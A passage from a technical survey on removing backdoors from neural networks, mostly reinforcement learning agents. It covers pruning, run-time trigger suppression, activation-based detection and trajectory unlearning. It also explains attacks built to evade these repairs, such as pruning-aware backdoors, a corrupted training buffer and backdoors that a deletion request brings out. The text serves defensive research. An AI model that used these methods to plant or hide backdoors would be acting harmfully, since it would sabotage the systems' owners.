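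A missing or swapped value network affects the search for a trigger much more than it affects the repair. Ranking and resetting neurons uses only the policy. PPO needs a value network to compute advantages, but the owner can train a new one on the true rewards in the clean environment. The new network might speed up the repair, because the original overestimates the value of triggered states until retraining corrects it.

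An owner in this position therefore needs a trigger from another source. SHINE's search uses its own model of the agent's recorded games, so a swapped value network shouldn't affect it. None of these researchers reports combining SHINE's search with BIRD's reset. Combining them would add little when SHINE's trigger is nearly exact, but it might help in cases like the moving patch, where SHINE's repair was incomplete.

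## Pruning and suppressing neurons tied to the trigger

Unlike BIRD, which needs a restored trigger to choose which neurons to reset, the pruning methods below choose neurons by studying how the network behaves on clean inputs. Researchers developed these methods mainly on classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. A backdoor usually makes a classifier assign triggered inputs to a class the attacker chose, and attack success is the share of triggered inputs assigned to that class.

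### Removing the silent neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) starts from the finding that triggers often activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, counting the whole output of one filter as a neuron. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, lowest average first, and stops when accuracy on clean inputs has dropped too far (by 4 percentage points in the paper's tests).

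Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the backdoor stops working. After that, it removes neurons that clean inputs need, and accuracy falls. A defender without the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has stopped working, so the only option is to keep pruning until accuracy falls.

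Liu and colleagues tested pruning on a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a recogniser of spoken digits triggered by a noise, and a traffic sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. The backdoors broke only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. At the 4-point limit, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

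They then built an attack that defeats pruning. The attacker prunes the silent neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then restores the pruned ones with lower biases so that they stay silent. The defender's pruning removes only these restored neurons. In the face recogniser, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

The full method therefore fine-tunes the network on clean data after pruning. Pruning removes the silent neurons, which clean fine-tuning can't change. A backdoor that shares its neurons with clean inputs survives pruning, but fine-tuning then changes its weights.

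| Classifier | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The table shows attack success. The combined repair never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. For traffic signs, attack success is the accuracy lost to the trigger, so any misread sign counts as a success.

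A backdoor can share neurons with clean inputs even if the attacker didn't design it to resist pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, that poisons training data without changing any labels. Pruning up to the same 4-point limit lowered attack success by at most 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had no effect in three of the test settings. The paper's explanation is that the network learns the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean inputs. The test did not include fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) applies both pruning and fine-tuning to a network that generates graphs, and attack success was still 95% after pruning 10% of the neurons.

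### Unlearning to expose the backdoor

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) look for the backdoor by deliberately damaging the network. The defender trains it to increase its error on a few hundred clean images until it does no better than guessing. Because the images contain no trigger, this mostly destroys the network's ability to classify clean images and leaves the backdoor in place.

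The defender then freezes the damaged weights and gives each filter a multiplier that starts at 1 and can move between 0 and 1. Using the same images, the defender trains only the multipliers to recover as much accuracy as possible. The defender treats filters whose multipliers end up close to zero as suspect and removes them from the original, undamaged network.

Recovery has to be coarser than unlearning, because if the defender could adjust every weight, recovery would reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues attribute the low multipliers to the network reusing backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean ones. A simpler explanation is that the damaged network tends to put every clean image in the attacker's class, so turning down the filters that push towards that class quickly reduces the error.

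On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 500 clean images were enough to cut average attack success across 12 attacks from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. The method removed between 28 and 155 neurons, depending on the attack, which supports the idea that classifier backdoors are compact. With 5,000 clean images, however, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks whose triggers cover the whole picture.

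*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* also trains the network backwards, but only to find suspicious neurons in the output layer, which has one neuron per class. The defender flags the neurons whose weights changed unusually much, restores the original network, resets the flagged neurons, and retrains the network with a penalty that pushes their weights away from the old direction. In one CIFAR-10 network, the method flagged two of the ten output neurons, including the one for the attacker's class. Eight rounds of retraining cut attack success from 99.9% to 0.5%.

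The paper also retested the two older methods, with very different results. Each cell below gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, followed by the remaining attack success.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fine-Pruning, tested by Li and colleagues | Fine-Pruning, tested later | Li and colleagues' method, own test | Li and colleagues' method, tested later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | −5.3 / 15% | −0.9 / 1% | −1.2 / 0.2% | −11.2 / 0% |
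| Faint overlay (Blended) | −7.9 / 68% | −1.8 / 10% | −0.5 / 0.3% | −23.1 / 0% |
| TrojanNN | −7.7 / 57% | −1.9 / 42% | −0.6 / 2% | −29.5 / 0% |

Both tests used 500 clean images and similar networks. The gap in the last two columns probably comes from how much each tester pruned, since the later test removed the backdoors completely but badly damaged the classifier. Li and colleagues recommend pruning until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, which leaves the tester to judge how much loss is too much. An owner who applies either method to a policy can't expect to match the published accuracy.

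### Suppressing the trigger at run time

A defender can also leave the weights alone and edit the signals inside the network. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, first tested the obvious edit, which is to find the direction in which the trigger moves the features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) and subtract it:

h′ = h − (h · u) u.

Here h is the list of features for one input and u is the trigger direction, scaled to length 1. Yu tested this method under favorable conditions, which included having 5,000 images with and without the trigger to compute u from, and tried removing up to 256 directions. Removing one direction always worked best, but even that worked well only against the patch.

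| Trigger | Average gap | Attack success after the best projection |
|---|---|---|
| Corner patch (BadNets) | −0.67 | 13.9% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | +0.11 | 68.3% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | +0.44 | 88.8% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | +0.75 | 94.1% |

The gap is m − (δ_t + δ_o), where m is the lead of the attacker's class over the next best class, δ_t is how far the projection lowers the score of the attacker's class, and δ_o is how far it raises the best other score. The classifier leaves the attacker's class when the gap is negative. Suppose a triggered image scores 12 for the attacker's class and 2 for the next best, and the projection changes these scores to 5 and 3. The projection has removed most of the trigger's effect, but the gap is still 2, so the classifier still chooses the attacker's class. Across 12 networks, the gap predicted almost perfectly how often the classifier's answer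 changed.

The trigger direction was almost parallel to the weights of the attacker's class, and clean images of that class depend on the same direction, so removing more of the signal isn't an easy fix.

The condition also applies to policies, which usually end in a linear layer that scores each action. A policy that samples its actions would benefit a little even when the classifier doesn't. With two actions, cutting the bad action's lead from 10 points to 2 lowers its probability from nearly 100% to 88%.

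InstantForget replaces projection with a gate. The gate measures how far an input's features lie from the clean average, relative to their normal spread, and flags inputs beyond a threshold set to flag about 10% of clean inputs. InstantForget then replaces the features of each flagged input with the average features of clean images from the other classes. Across the four triggers, attack success fell from 99.5% to 7.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. On two of eight network types, the gate flagged only 27% and 10% of triggered inputs, respectively. When Yu trained a backdoor to keep triggered features close to the clean average, attack success stayed at 99.6%, even though the gate flagged most triggered inputs.

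For agents, the replacement is a bigger problem than the gate. Every flagged image gets the same features and therefore the same answer, so low attack success shows only that this answer isn't the attacker's. When Yu applied the replacement to all images, accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. A policy with this defence would use the same action probabilities in every flagged state. In Breakout, the paddle would move without regard to the ball on every flagged screen, including about one in ten clean screens.

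### What a trigger does to a policy's neurons

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) looked for traces of a trigger inside a trojaned agent. The agent crosses a grid with a river of lava to reach a goal. The trigger is a few extra lava squares that form a cross with the river, which makes the agent walk into the lava. They call this an in-distribution trigger because it consists of things the agent normally sees.

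Filters that clean the input don't stop such triggers. In Breakout, Vyas and colleagues used a missing brick as the trigger and applied the "safe subspace" projection of Bharti and colleagues. The projection removed a white corner patch but left the missing brick visible to the agent, whose score didn't improve. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

The trigger was easier to detect from the lava agent's neurons. Vyas and colleagues compared the 256 neurons of one layer in 1,000 episodes with the trigger in view and 1,000 with the goal in view. Some neurons responded much more strongly to the trigger, while others hardly differed. They then recorded the normal range of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and flagged an episode when too many outputs fell outside that range. The best version caught 92% of the triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of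 the clean ones. Kiourti and colleagues had found no distinct cluster for the trigger in their Breakout agent, but counting extreme outputs can detect changes in single neurons that clustering misses.

This is good evidence that a defender can detect such a trigger, but it doesn't show which neurons to prune. States where the agent sees the goal are only one kind of clean state, so a neuron that distinguishes them from triggered states may respond to any nearby lava. Making the same comparison in the benign agent would help distinguish neurons that respond to the trigger from those that respond to lava in general, but the paper doesn't report it. Vyas and colleagues didn't remove any neurons, and suggest handing control to a human when the detector flags a trigger.

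### No test on a trojaned agent so far

I found no published test of pruning on a trojaned reinforcement learning agent, though the defence section of a recent attack paper may contain one. Wang and colleagues cite *Fine-Pruning* for the defence they tried on their BackdooRL victim agents, but they report only the fine-tuning. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) uses reinforcement learning as the pruning method, training an agent to choose which neurons to remove from a backdoored network. BIRD comes closest, but it combines zeroing neurons with retraining, so the effect of zeroing alone can't be determined.

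The attack in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* looks well suited to repair by pruning. The attacker edits a finished policy so that one path through the network carries the trigger's signal to the target action. A lemma in the paper states that, on clean inputs, the edited policy has the same expected return as the original policy with that path pruned. Pruning the path should therefore not reduce clean return any further, because the attacker's edit has already caused that loss. SHINE failed against this backdoor in Pong and Breakout, so pruning would be worth testing, though the defender would still have to find the path.

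### Why policies are harder to prune

The classifier methods need clean inputs with correct labels, both to find suspicious neurons and to decide when to stop pruning. A policy has no list of correct actions to serve as labels. The defender could use the suspect policy's own actions, but only in states without the trigger. Measuring the return instead takes many games. At a winning rate of about 50%, the standard error over 100 games is 5 percentage points, so a 4-point loss would be hard to distinguish from noise. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 games, and the defender has to repeat the measurement as pruning continues.

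Policies are also often small. Liu and colleagues had to remove more than two thirds of a layer, which a classifier with hundreds of spare filters can tolerate, but Ma and colleagues' control policies have far fewer neurons to spare. Those policies use tanh neurons, whose output can be positive or negative. Fine-Pruning ranks neurons by their average output, so it would treat a tanh neuron that swings between −1 and 1 but averages zero as inactive, even though it is one of the most active. A defender would have to rank neurons by the size or spread of their output instead.

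Li and colleagues also report that their method struggles with lightweight networks and with attacks that poison 1% of the data or less. Kiourti and colleagues' attacker needed to poison only 0.025% of the screens. The comparison is loose because false rewards affect training differently from false labels, but it suggests the method may struggle against an attack that poisons so few screens.

In a policy's output layer, the method that flags whole classes would flag whole actions. A Breakout policy has only four actions, so resetting the "move left" output would erase what the agent has learned about when to move left. An untargeted backdoor might not favor any one action, so the method might have no action to flag.

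### An example of the lost return

Errors also build up over an episode. In an invented game, a paddle moves left or right to catch a ball. Each catch earns one point, and the first miss ends the game. The ball comes down on the right 95% of the time and on the left 5% of the time, and the policy makes one decision per ball. The trojaned policy gives the correct move a logit 4 higher than the other move's, so it chooses correctly with a probability of 98.2%.

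The backdoor uses one neuron. With the trigger on the screen, the neuron adds 8 points to "left". It also responds to clean screens on which the ball is on the left, where it supplies 3 of the 4 points of the lead. Pruning it removes the backdoor completely, but lowers the probability of catching a left-side ball to 73.1%. The overall chance of a catch becomes

0.95 × 0.982 + 0.05 × 0.731 = 0.969.

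If q is the chance of a catch, the expected number of catches before the first miss is q ÷ (1 − q).

| | Chance of a catch | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, before pruning | 98.2% | 54.6 |
| Trigger on every screen, before pruning | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| After pruning, with or without the trigger | 96.9% | 31.8 |

The agent makes the right move only 1.3 percentage points less often, within the 4-point limit that Liu and colleagues used, but it loses 42% of its clean score. Recovery is 58%, even though the backdoor is completely gone. Discounting would hide most of this damage. If the ball returns every 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted return falls by only about 6%, because it gives little weight to the later catches that the agent no longer survives to make.

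Fine-Pruning might well choose this neuron even without a trigger, since it's silent on 95% of clean screens and its average output is low. Clean fine-tuning would probably recover much of the lost score, because the agent still meets left-side balls regularly and other neurons can learn to handle them. Fine-tuning would help less with situations that a skilled agent almost never reaches, such as when a humanoid is about to lose its balance. Neurons that handle those situations look silent in recordings of good play. The agent needs them only after it has made a mistake, and a pruned agent makes more mistakes.

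## Deleting poisoned trajectories from offline agents

Besides searching the network for the backdoor, as in pruning, the owner of an offline agent can search the recordings the agent learned from. If someone poisoned part of that data, as in the BAFFLE datasets, the owner can try to undo its effect on the agent. Researchers also call this unlearning, but it aims to remove the influence of particular recordings, whereas the earlier repairs tried to remove a particular behaviour.

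### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means deleting the poisoned trajectories and training a new agent on the rest, with the same algorithm and settings. The new agent has never seen the deleted data, so that data cannot influence it. The BAFFLE tests suggest that this would remove a backdoor, since the triggers did little harm to agents trained on clean data.

The drawback is the compute needed to retrain. The owner can reduce it by splitting the data into shards in advance and training one agent on each, so that deleting a trajectory means retraining only one agent. This helps little when the poisoned trajectories are scattered. If 100 of them are spread at random across ten shards, every shard almost certainly contains some, and the owner has to retrain all ten agents.

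Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing agent instead of retraining it from scratch. If A is the training algorithm, D the full dataset and D_f the part to forget, the adjusted agent should behave like A(D without D_f), the agent that exact unlearning would have produced. The owner deletes whole trajectories because offline algorithms estimate the value of each step from the next one, and removing single steps would interrupt that sequence.

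### TrajDeleter's two phases

Gong, Li and colleagues, in *TrajDeleter*, presented what they call the first practical method for making offline agents forget trajectories. Gong also led the work on BAFFLE. The method uses the agent's Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It starts from a copy π′ of the original policy π and runs a forgetting phase that solves

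maximise E_{s∼D_m}[Q′(s, π′(s))] − λ · E_{s∼D_f}[Q′(s, π′(s))].

D_m is the data to keep, Q′ is the Q-function of the new policy, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on forgetting relative to the rest of the objective. Each update draws a batch of trajectories from both sets. On the kept data, the policy moves towards actions with a positive advantage, as in ordinary training. On the data to forget, the sign is reversed, so the policy moves away from actions that Q′ rates highly. Q′ keeps learning from the recorded rewards in both sets.

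Pushing a policy in two directions at once can destabilise it, so a convergence phase follows that uses only the kept data. This phase minimises the distance between Q′(s, a) and the fixed original Q(s, a) while continuing to improve the policy with the ordinary update. This moves the agent's expected returns back towards those of the original agent.

Gong and colleagues support the convergence phase with a theorem, but its assumptions fit a trojaned agent poorly. The theorem requires that no state be much more common in play than in the dataset, but the kept data may contain no triggered states. The proof also treats the original policy as close to optimal. The theorem therefore gives an owner some reassurance about clean play, but it does not cover how the agent responds to the trigger.

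### Forgetting a state and repairing it

Gong and colleagues consider a trajectory forgotten when the agent performs worse in that trajectory's states. This is an odd goal for backdoor repair, which is meant to make the agent perform well in those states.

This simplified, invented example illustrates how the forgetting phase affects a poisoned state. A walking robot sees the trigger and can fall, keep walking or twist sideways. Because of the false rewards, the Q-function assigns these actions values of 10, 6 and 1, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The expected value is 9.5, so only falling has a positive advantage.

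| Action | Estimated value | Probability | Change in score, per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 10 | 90% | −0.45 |
| Keep walking | 6 | 8% | +0.28 |
| Twist sideways | 1 | 2% | +0.17 |

The update works at first because the attacker's inflated reward makes the method push the bad action down hardest. But once the expected value drops below 6, walking counts as better than average, so the updates push against it too. After enough updates, the robot always twists sideways. The convergence phase doesn't correct this because it never visits the triggered state. An owner might stop the forgetting at the right moment by luck, but the objective doesn't identify the right action.

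Bad performance on the deleted data is also weak evidence of forgetting. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) point out that a model retrained without some random clean samples should still do well on them, because it has learned from similar ones. A model may also do badly on the deleted samples but still retain some information about them. Gong and colleagues accept that poor performance on a trajectory doesn't guarantee that the agent has forgotten it.

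### What the tests measured

Gong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, with agents from six offline algorithms. They removed 1% or 5% of the dataset, for a total of 36 combinations. The forgetting phase took 8,000 training steps and the convergence phase took 2,000, compared with 1 million for retraining.

TrajAuditor tests whether an agent has forgotten a trajectory. It fine-tunes the original agent on the full dataset five times and records the values that these copies assign to each step of the trajectory, with a little noise added to the states. If the unlearned agent's values fall well outside the range of the copies' values, TrajAuditor classifies the trajectory as forgotten. Its F1 score averaged about 0.88. It seldom mistook an unseen trajectory for one the agent had learned from, but it missed about a fifth of those the agent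 had learned from.

The table shows the share of deleted trajectories that the auditor still recognised, averaged over the six algorithms and both deletion sizes. The random-reward method assigns random rewards to the unwanted trajectories and then fine-tunes the agent.

| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 199–223 min |
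| Fine-tuning on the kept data | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% | 3.2–3.7 min |
| Random rewards | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% | 3.2–3.5 min |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 3.2–3.4 min |

TrajDeleter produced results close to those of retraining in about a sixtieth of the time. The auditor still recognised 77% to 82% of the trajectories in the kept data, about as many as after retraining. The average returns differed from those of the retrained agents by 2.2%, 0.9% and 1.6%. Random rewards reduced the agents' return by 11.4%.

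The convergence phase accounts for much of the preserved return. When Gong and colleagues left it out after a 5% deletion, the Hopper agents' average return was 1,272 lower, a difference of more than a third of the original agents' return, and the Walker2D agents' was 576 lower. Half-Cheetah agents did slightly better without it. Forgetting hardly changed in any task, which suggests that the two phases have largely separate effects.

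In Hopper and Walker2D, much of the deleted data probably still influenced agents trained with one algorithm, PLAS-P. The auditor recognised between 40.5% and 60.7% of the trajectories that TrajDeleter should have removed from these agents. Gong and colleagues suggest that the auditor was inaccurate, since it missed many known training trajectories in PLAS-P agents. That doesn't explain the result, because an auditor that misses trajectories makes forgetting look more complete. In Walker2D, it also missed only about a fifth of the known training trajectories, as with the other algorithms. In retrained PLAS-P agents for the two tasks, it recognised at most 4.3% of the deleted trajectories.

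With the other five algorithms, TrajDeleter often scored better than retraining. In Hopper agents trained with TD3+BC, the auditor recognised 7.2% to 9.8% of the deleted trajectories after retraining and none after TrajDeleter. Retrained agents never saw the deleted data, so TrajDeleter can't have removed it more thoroughly. Part of TrajDeleter's high score comes from its forgetting phase, which lowers the same values that the auditor examines. A low recognition rate may mean that the agent has learned to assign unusually low values to those states.

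### The test on poisoned trajectories

Gong and colleagues tested the method on poisoned data, but not on a backdoor. They set the actions in 1% or 5% of the trajectories to 1.5 times their mean value. The poison contained no trigger and harmed the agents' ordinary play. The table gives average returns.

| Agent | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 3,357 | 5,761 | 3,868 |
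| 1% poisoned | 2,169 | 5,263 | 3,127 |
| 1% poisoned, after TrajDeleter | 3,299 | 6,029 | 3,949 |
| 5% poisoned | 2,059 | 5,455 | 3,158 |
| 5% poisoned, after TrajDeleter | 3,421 | 5,679 | 3,855 |

All the agents recovered to within 5% of the clean agents' performance. This is a good result for ordinary poisoning, where the poisoned and clean recordings contain much the same states, so the kept data includes the right action for almost every state that the poison affected. With a backdoor, the triggered states may appear only in the poisoned recordings, in which case deleting them leaves no examples of the right action in those states.

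The test also has no fine-tuning baseline. Both phases train on clean data, which might have repaired much of the damage without any forgetting. In the earlier tests on BAFFLE agents, fine-tuning on clean data left most of the backdoor in place, so success here is weak evidence that TrajDeleter can remove a hidden trigger. Running it on a BAFFLE agent with the full list of poisoned trajectories, then measuring the agent's return with the trigger present, could settle the question.

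### Why the owner needs a list

TrajDeleter takes the original agent with its Q-function, the full dataset, and a list of trajectories to forget. It treats all other trajectories as good data. If some of those are poisoned, the forgetting phase trains the agent to do well on them, as measured by its own inflated value estimates, and the convergence phase keeps the Q-function close to the values that the poisoned agent learned.

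Exact unlearning also depends on how complete the list of poisoned data is. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers whose owners had found only part of the manipulated data. The attacker had put a small white patch on 1% of the training images and changed their labels. Even when the owner knew 80% of these images and retrained from scratch without them, the backdoor remained. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the 100 unidentified images were enough to plant it again. Schoepf and Foster (2024) also conclude in *Potion* that unidentified poisoned data plants the trigger again during retraining.

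The TrajDeleter results suggest that offline agents may be just as sensitive. In Hopper, poisoning 1% of the trajectories cut the return by 35.4%, and poisoning 5% cut it by 38.6%. Deleting four fifths of the poisoned trajectories from the 5% dataset would still leave about 1% poisoned, enough to do nearly as much damage.

Some methods can work when only part of the poisoned data has been identified. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that are unusually important for the identified samples, removed a patch backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the poisoned images. It also considerably reduced accuracy on normal images, and it failed completely when the poisoning swapped labels between two classes. Schoepf and Foster built a variant that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. None of these researchers tested the method on a reinforcement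 learning policy.

An owner could also use the known bad samples to find the rest. Goel and colleagues expect this to be hard when the identified set is small and each sample has many dimensions, like their images of 3,072 values. A Hopper observation has only 11 values, so the search may be easier. An owner who has restored the trigger could also look for it in the recorded states. Looking for false rewards is less reliable, because the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* never alters a reward.

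Approximate unlearning can fail even with a complete list of the poisoned samples. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight approximate methods every poisoned sample, and none undid all the kinds of poisoning they tried on image classifiers and language models. They conclude that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods for image classifiers, found that their success against poison varies widely with the type of attack and its setting. Retraining took Gong and colleagues less than four hours on a server with one graphics card, so an owner with a complete list has little reason to accept an approximation for a small offline agent.

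An owner who no longer has the training data can't use TrajDeleter. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Subtract the Corruption*, for models trained on mislabelled or backdoored data. They compute a correction to the weights from a small proxy set of corrupted samples, which need not come from the original training data, and report that it nearly eliminates backdoors with little loss of performance. For an offline agent, the owner could build such a set by adding a restored trigger to a few recordings, but the result would then depend on the quality of that trigger.

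### Forgetting the actions but keeping the task

In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) set a goal closer to repair. Their agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as household chores in a simulator. An agent should stop reproducing certain sequences of actions but still complete the tasks in which they occurred. Their motivating case is a poisoned recording in which an agent puts an alarm clock on a desk and needlessly runs a microwave on the way. Because the task succeeds, the recording earns a positive reward, and an agent trained on it learns the extra step.

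Shi and Wang's method adds the unwanted trajectory to a group of the agent's own attempts at the same task and gives it a reward slightly below the worst of them. Each trajectory's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Suppose four attempts each earn 10 and the unwanted trajectory gets 9.9. If the average and spread include all five, the real attempts get an advantage of +0.5 and the unwanted one −2, so the agent learns from a difference that the method itself created. Shi and Wang therefore calculate the average and spread from the real attempts only, and cap the penalty. With a cap of 0.1, the real attempts get an advantage of 0 and the unwanted trajectory gets −0.1.

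The agent's own attempts provide evidence, which TrajDeleter lacks, about what else works in the same situation. Shi and Wang report that the agents forgot the chosen trajectories and kept their success rates in two simulated environments, one for household tasks and one for online shopping. However, the agent must be able to act in the environment, which the owner of an offline agent may not be able to arrange. Someone also still has to identify the bad trajectories in advance.

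### A deletion that brings a backdoor out

Deleting data can also make an agent worse. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind BackdooRL) describes a backdoor in offline agents that stays mostly dormant after training and emerges when the provider honours a permitted deletion request. Some of the data the attacker contributes suppresses the bad behaviour, and the attacker later asks the provider to delete that part. The provider meets the usual standard for unlearning, because it ends up with exactly the agent it would have had without the deleted data, but that agent has a working backdoor.

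Wang and colleagues tested this on Hopper and Walker2D with three offline algorithms, TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL. They ran 100 episodes for each combination and showed the trigger for up to ten consecutive steps, starting at a random moment. They measured the relative drop, the return lost to the trigger divided by the return without it. In the main test, the provider deleted the data by exact retraining. In a control, it deleted the same number of randomly chosen clean trajectories.

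| Agent | Return lost to the trigger, before any deletion | After deleting clean data | After deleting the restraining data | Rise in relative drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 | 20.9 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 | 26.0 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 | 13.3 |
| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 | 21.2 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 | 39.2 |
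| Walker2D, IQL | 218 | −154 | 464 | 19.6 |

The last column compares the agent before any deletion with the agent after the provider deleted the restraining data. The relative drop caused by the trigger rose by 23.4 points on average, from 10.1% to 33.5%. After clean data was deleted instead, the drop was smaller in four of the six cases and slightly larger in the other two, so the increase evidently came from which data was deleted rather than from retraining on a smaller dataset. The control agents came from separate training runs, however, so small differences between the columns mean little.

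The relative drop also depends on the agent's return without the trigger, which changed during retraining. In Hopper with IQL, that return fell from 3,600 to 2,825. If both losses are divided by 3,600, the relative drop rises by only about 5 points instead of 13.3. In Walker2D with BCQ, the return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654, while the triggered return barely moved, from 1,822 to 1,777, so the deletion improved that agent only when the trigger was absent. Dividing by the return without the trigger before deletion in all six cases leaves the average rise almost unchanged, at about 24 points, but makes the rises vary much more between cases.

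Wang and colleagues repeated three of the six cases with TrajDeleter instead of retraining. The relative drop rose by 14.4, 20.7 and 35.7 points, which is 69% to 91% of the rise after exact retraining. They suggest that TrajDeleter left slight traces of the deleted data, which still restrained the backdoor. That may be true of the two BCQ agents, but in Hopper with TD3+BC the drop after deletion was nearly the same with both methods, 25.1% and 25.7%, and the rise was smaller with TrajDeleter because the drop before deletion was larger. Either way, the test supports the claim that TrajDeleter removes the influence of data, because the deletion changed how the agents behaved, and this evidence doesn't rely on the auditor's verdict.

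### How far the attack reaches

The attack has several limits, most of which Wang and colleagues state. Before the deletion, the trigger already reduced the return of the Hopper agent trained with IQL by 26.0%, so a careful provider who tested the trigger would have noticed the backdoor. Wang and colleagues chose the attack's settings separately for each task and algorithm and don't claim that one configuration would work on an unknown agent. All the tests used simulated robots, so the danger to real ones is a hypothesis.

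The attack also needs a provider that records which batch each trajectory came from, lets a contributor withdraw one batch, and keeps the contributor's other data. It doesn't work if the provider can't verify where the batches came from or deletes a contributor's data only as a whole. An honest owner can run into the same problem while cleaning up a dataset, because deleting only part of a suspicious contribution might remove the data that kept the rest harmless.

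Screening deletion requests isn't a sufficient defence. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) activated backdoors in image classifiers by having them unlearn unaltered samples.

Wang and colleagues offer no tested defence, but they suggest auditing an agent's trigger-related behaviour immediately before and after each deletion. The audit should probably vary when the trigger appears. Before the deletion, the Walker2D agent trained with IQL lost 12.7% of its return when the trigger appeared for up to ten steps in a row, but 54.5% when it appeared once every 50 steps. With TD3+BC, the losses were 4.0% and 34.6%. A provider who tried both schedules would have caught both backdoors, which looked fairly well hidden under the first.

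Wang and colleagues had the trigger, but a provider usually won't. It would have to search for one after every deletion, and both BIRD and SHINE need an environment to run the agent in. Providers often choose offline training because they have no such environment. Without one, a provider can still compare the agent's actions on a fixed set of recorded states before and after each deletion, but the comparison may show nothing if none of those states contains the trigger.

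## Backdoors that survive retraining or return after it

Owners often keep training a repaired policy to adapt it to a new task or a changed environment. Most repair results so far come from a single measurement soon after the repair. A backdoor can reappear later if the software that planted it is still in use, the attacker built it to outlast fine-tuning, or the repair only hid it. The deletion attack on offline agents showed how a harmless-looking change can bring out a backdoor.

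### Retraining with infected software

During training, a rollout buffer stores the agent's observations, actions and rewards, which the algorithm uses to update the policy. Most developers take this component from a public library and never inspect it. In TrojanentRL, one of the two attacks in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, the attacker replaces the buffer with a corrupted version. On about one step in 4,000 or 5,000, the corrupted buffer tampers with the observation and changes the reward to favour the attacker's target action. The attack doesn't alter the network's architecture or the main training script.

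The paper reports that agents trained this way for 80 million steps in each of six Atari games kept 76% to 100% of a benign agent's clean return. The trigger cut their return by 41% to 100%, compared with 53% to 98% for TrojDRL, which needs access to the whole training run.

The TrojanentRL paper says that its backdoor survives full retraining, but it reports no experiment in which an owner retrains an infected agent. The claim hardly needs one for training from scratch, because an owner who starts again with the same buffer repeats the run that produced the backdoor. Changing the network's architecture doesn't help.

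The paper extends the claim to every defence that fine-tunes or retrains, including SHINE and BIRD, but the claim is less certain for these. At one poisoned step in 4,000, a repair lasting a million steps would contain only 250 poisoned steps, compared with 20,000 in the original run. That may be too few to preserve the backdoor. But the buffer also contains a detector for the trigger. If the restored trigger were close enough to activate the detector, the buffer would replace the true rewards with false ones, and the repair would teach the agent the bad action again. The paper ran SHINE and BIRD only against its other attack, so it tested neither possibility.

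All of this assumes that the owner repairs the agent with the infected training software. With a clean copy, the paper notes, the policy is much like one trojaned by the weaker TrojDRL attack. An ordinary repair would then probably work, since BIRD reached average returns of 20.0 in Pong, 275 in Breakout and 548 in Space Invaders against TrojDRL agents in the paper's tests. The owner should therefore check the training software before trying to repair the weights.

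### Backdoors built to outlast fine-tuning

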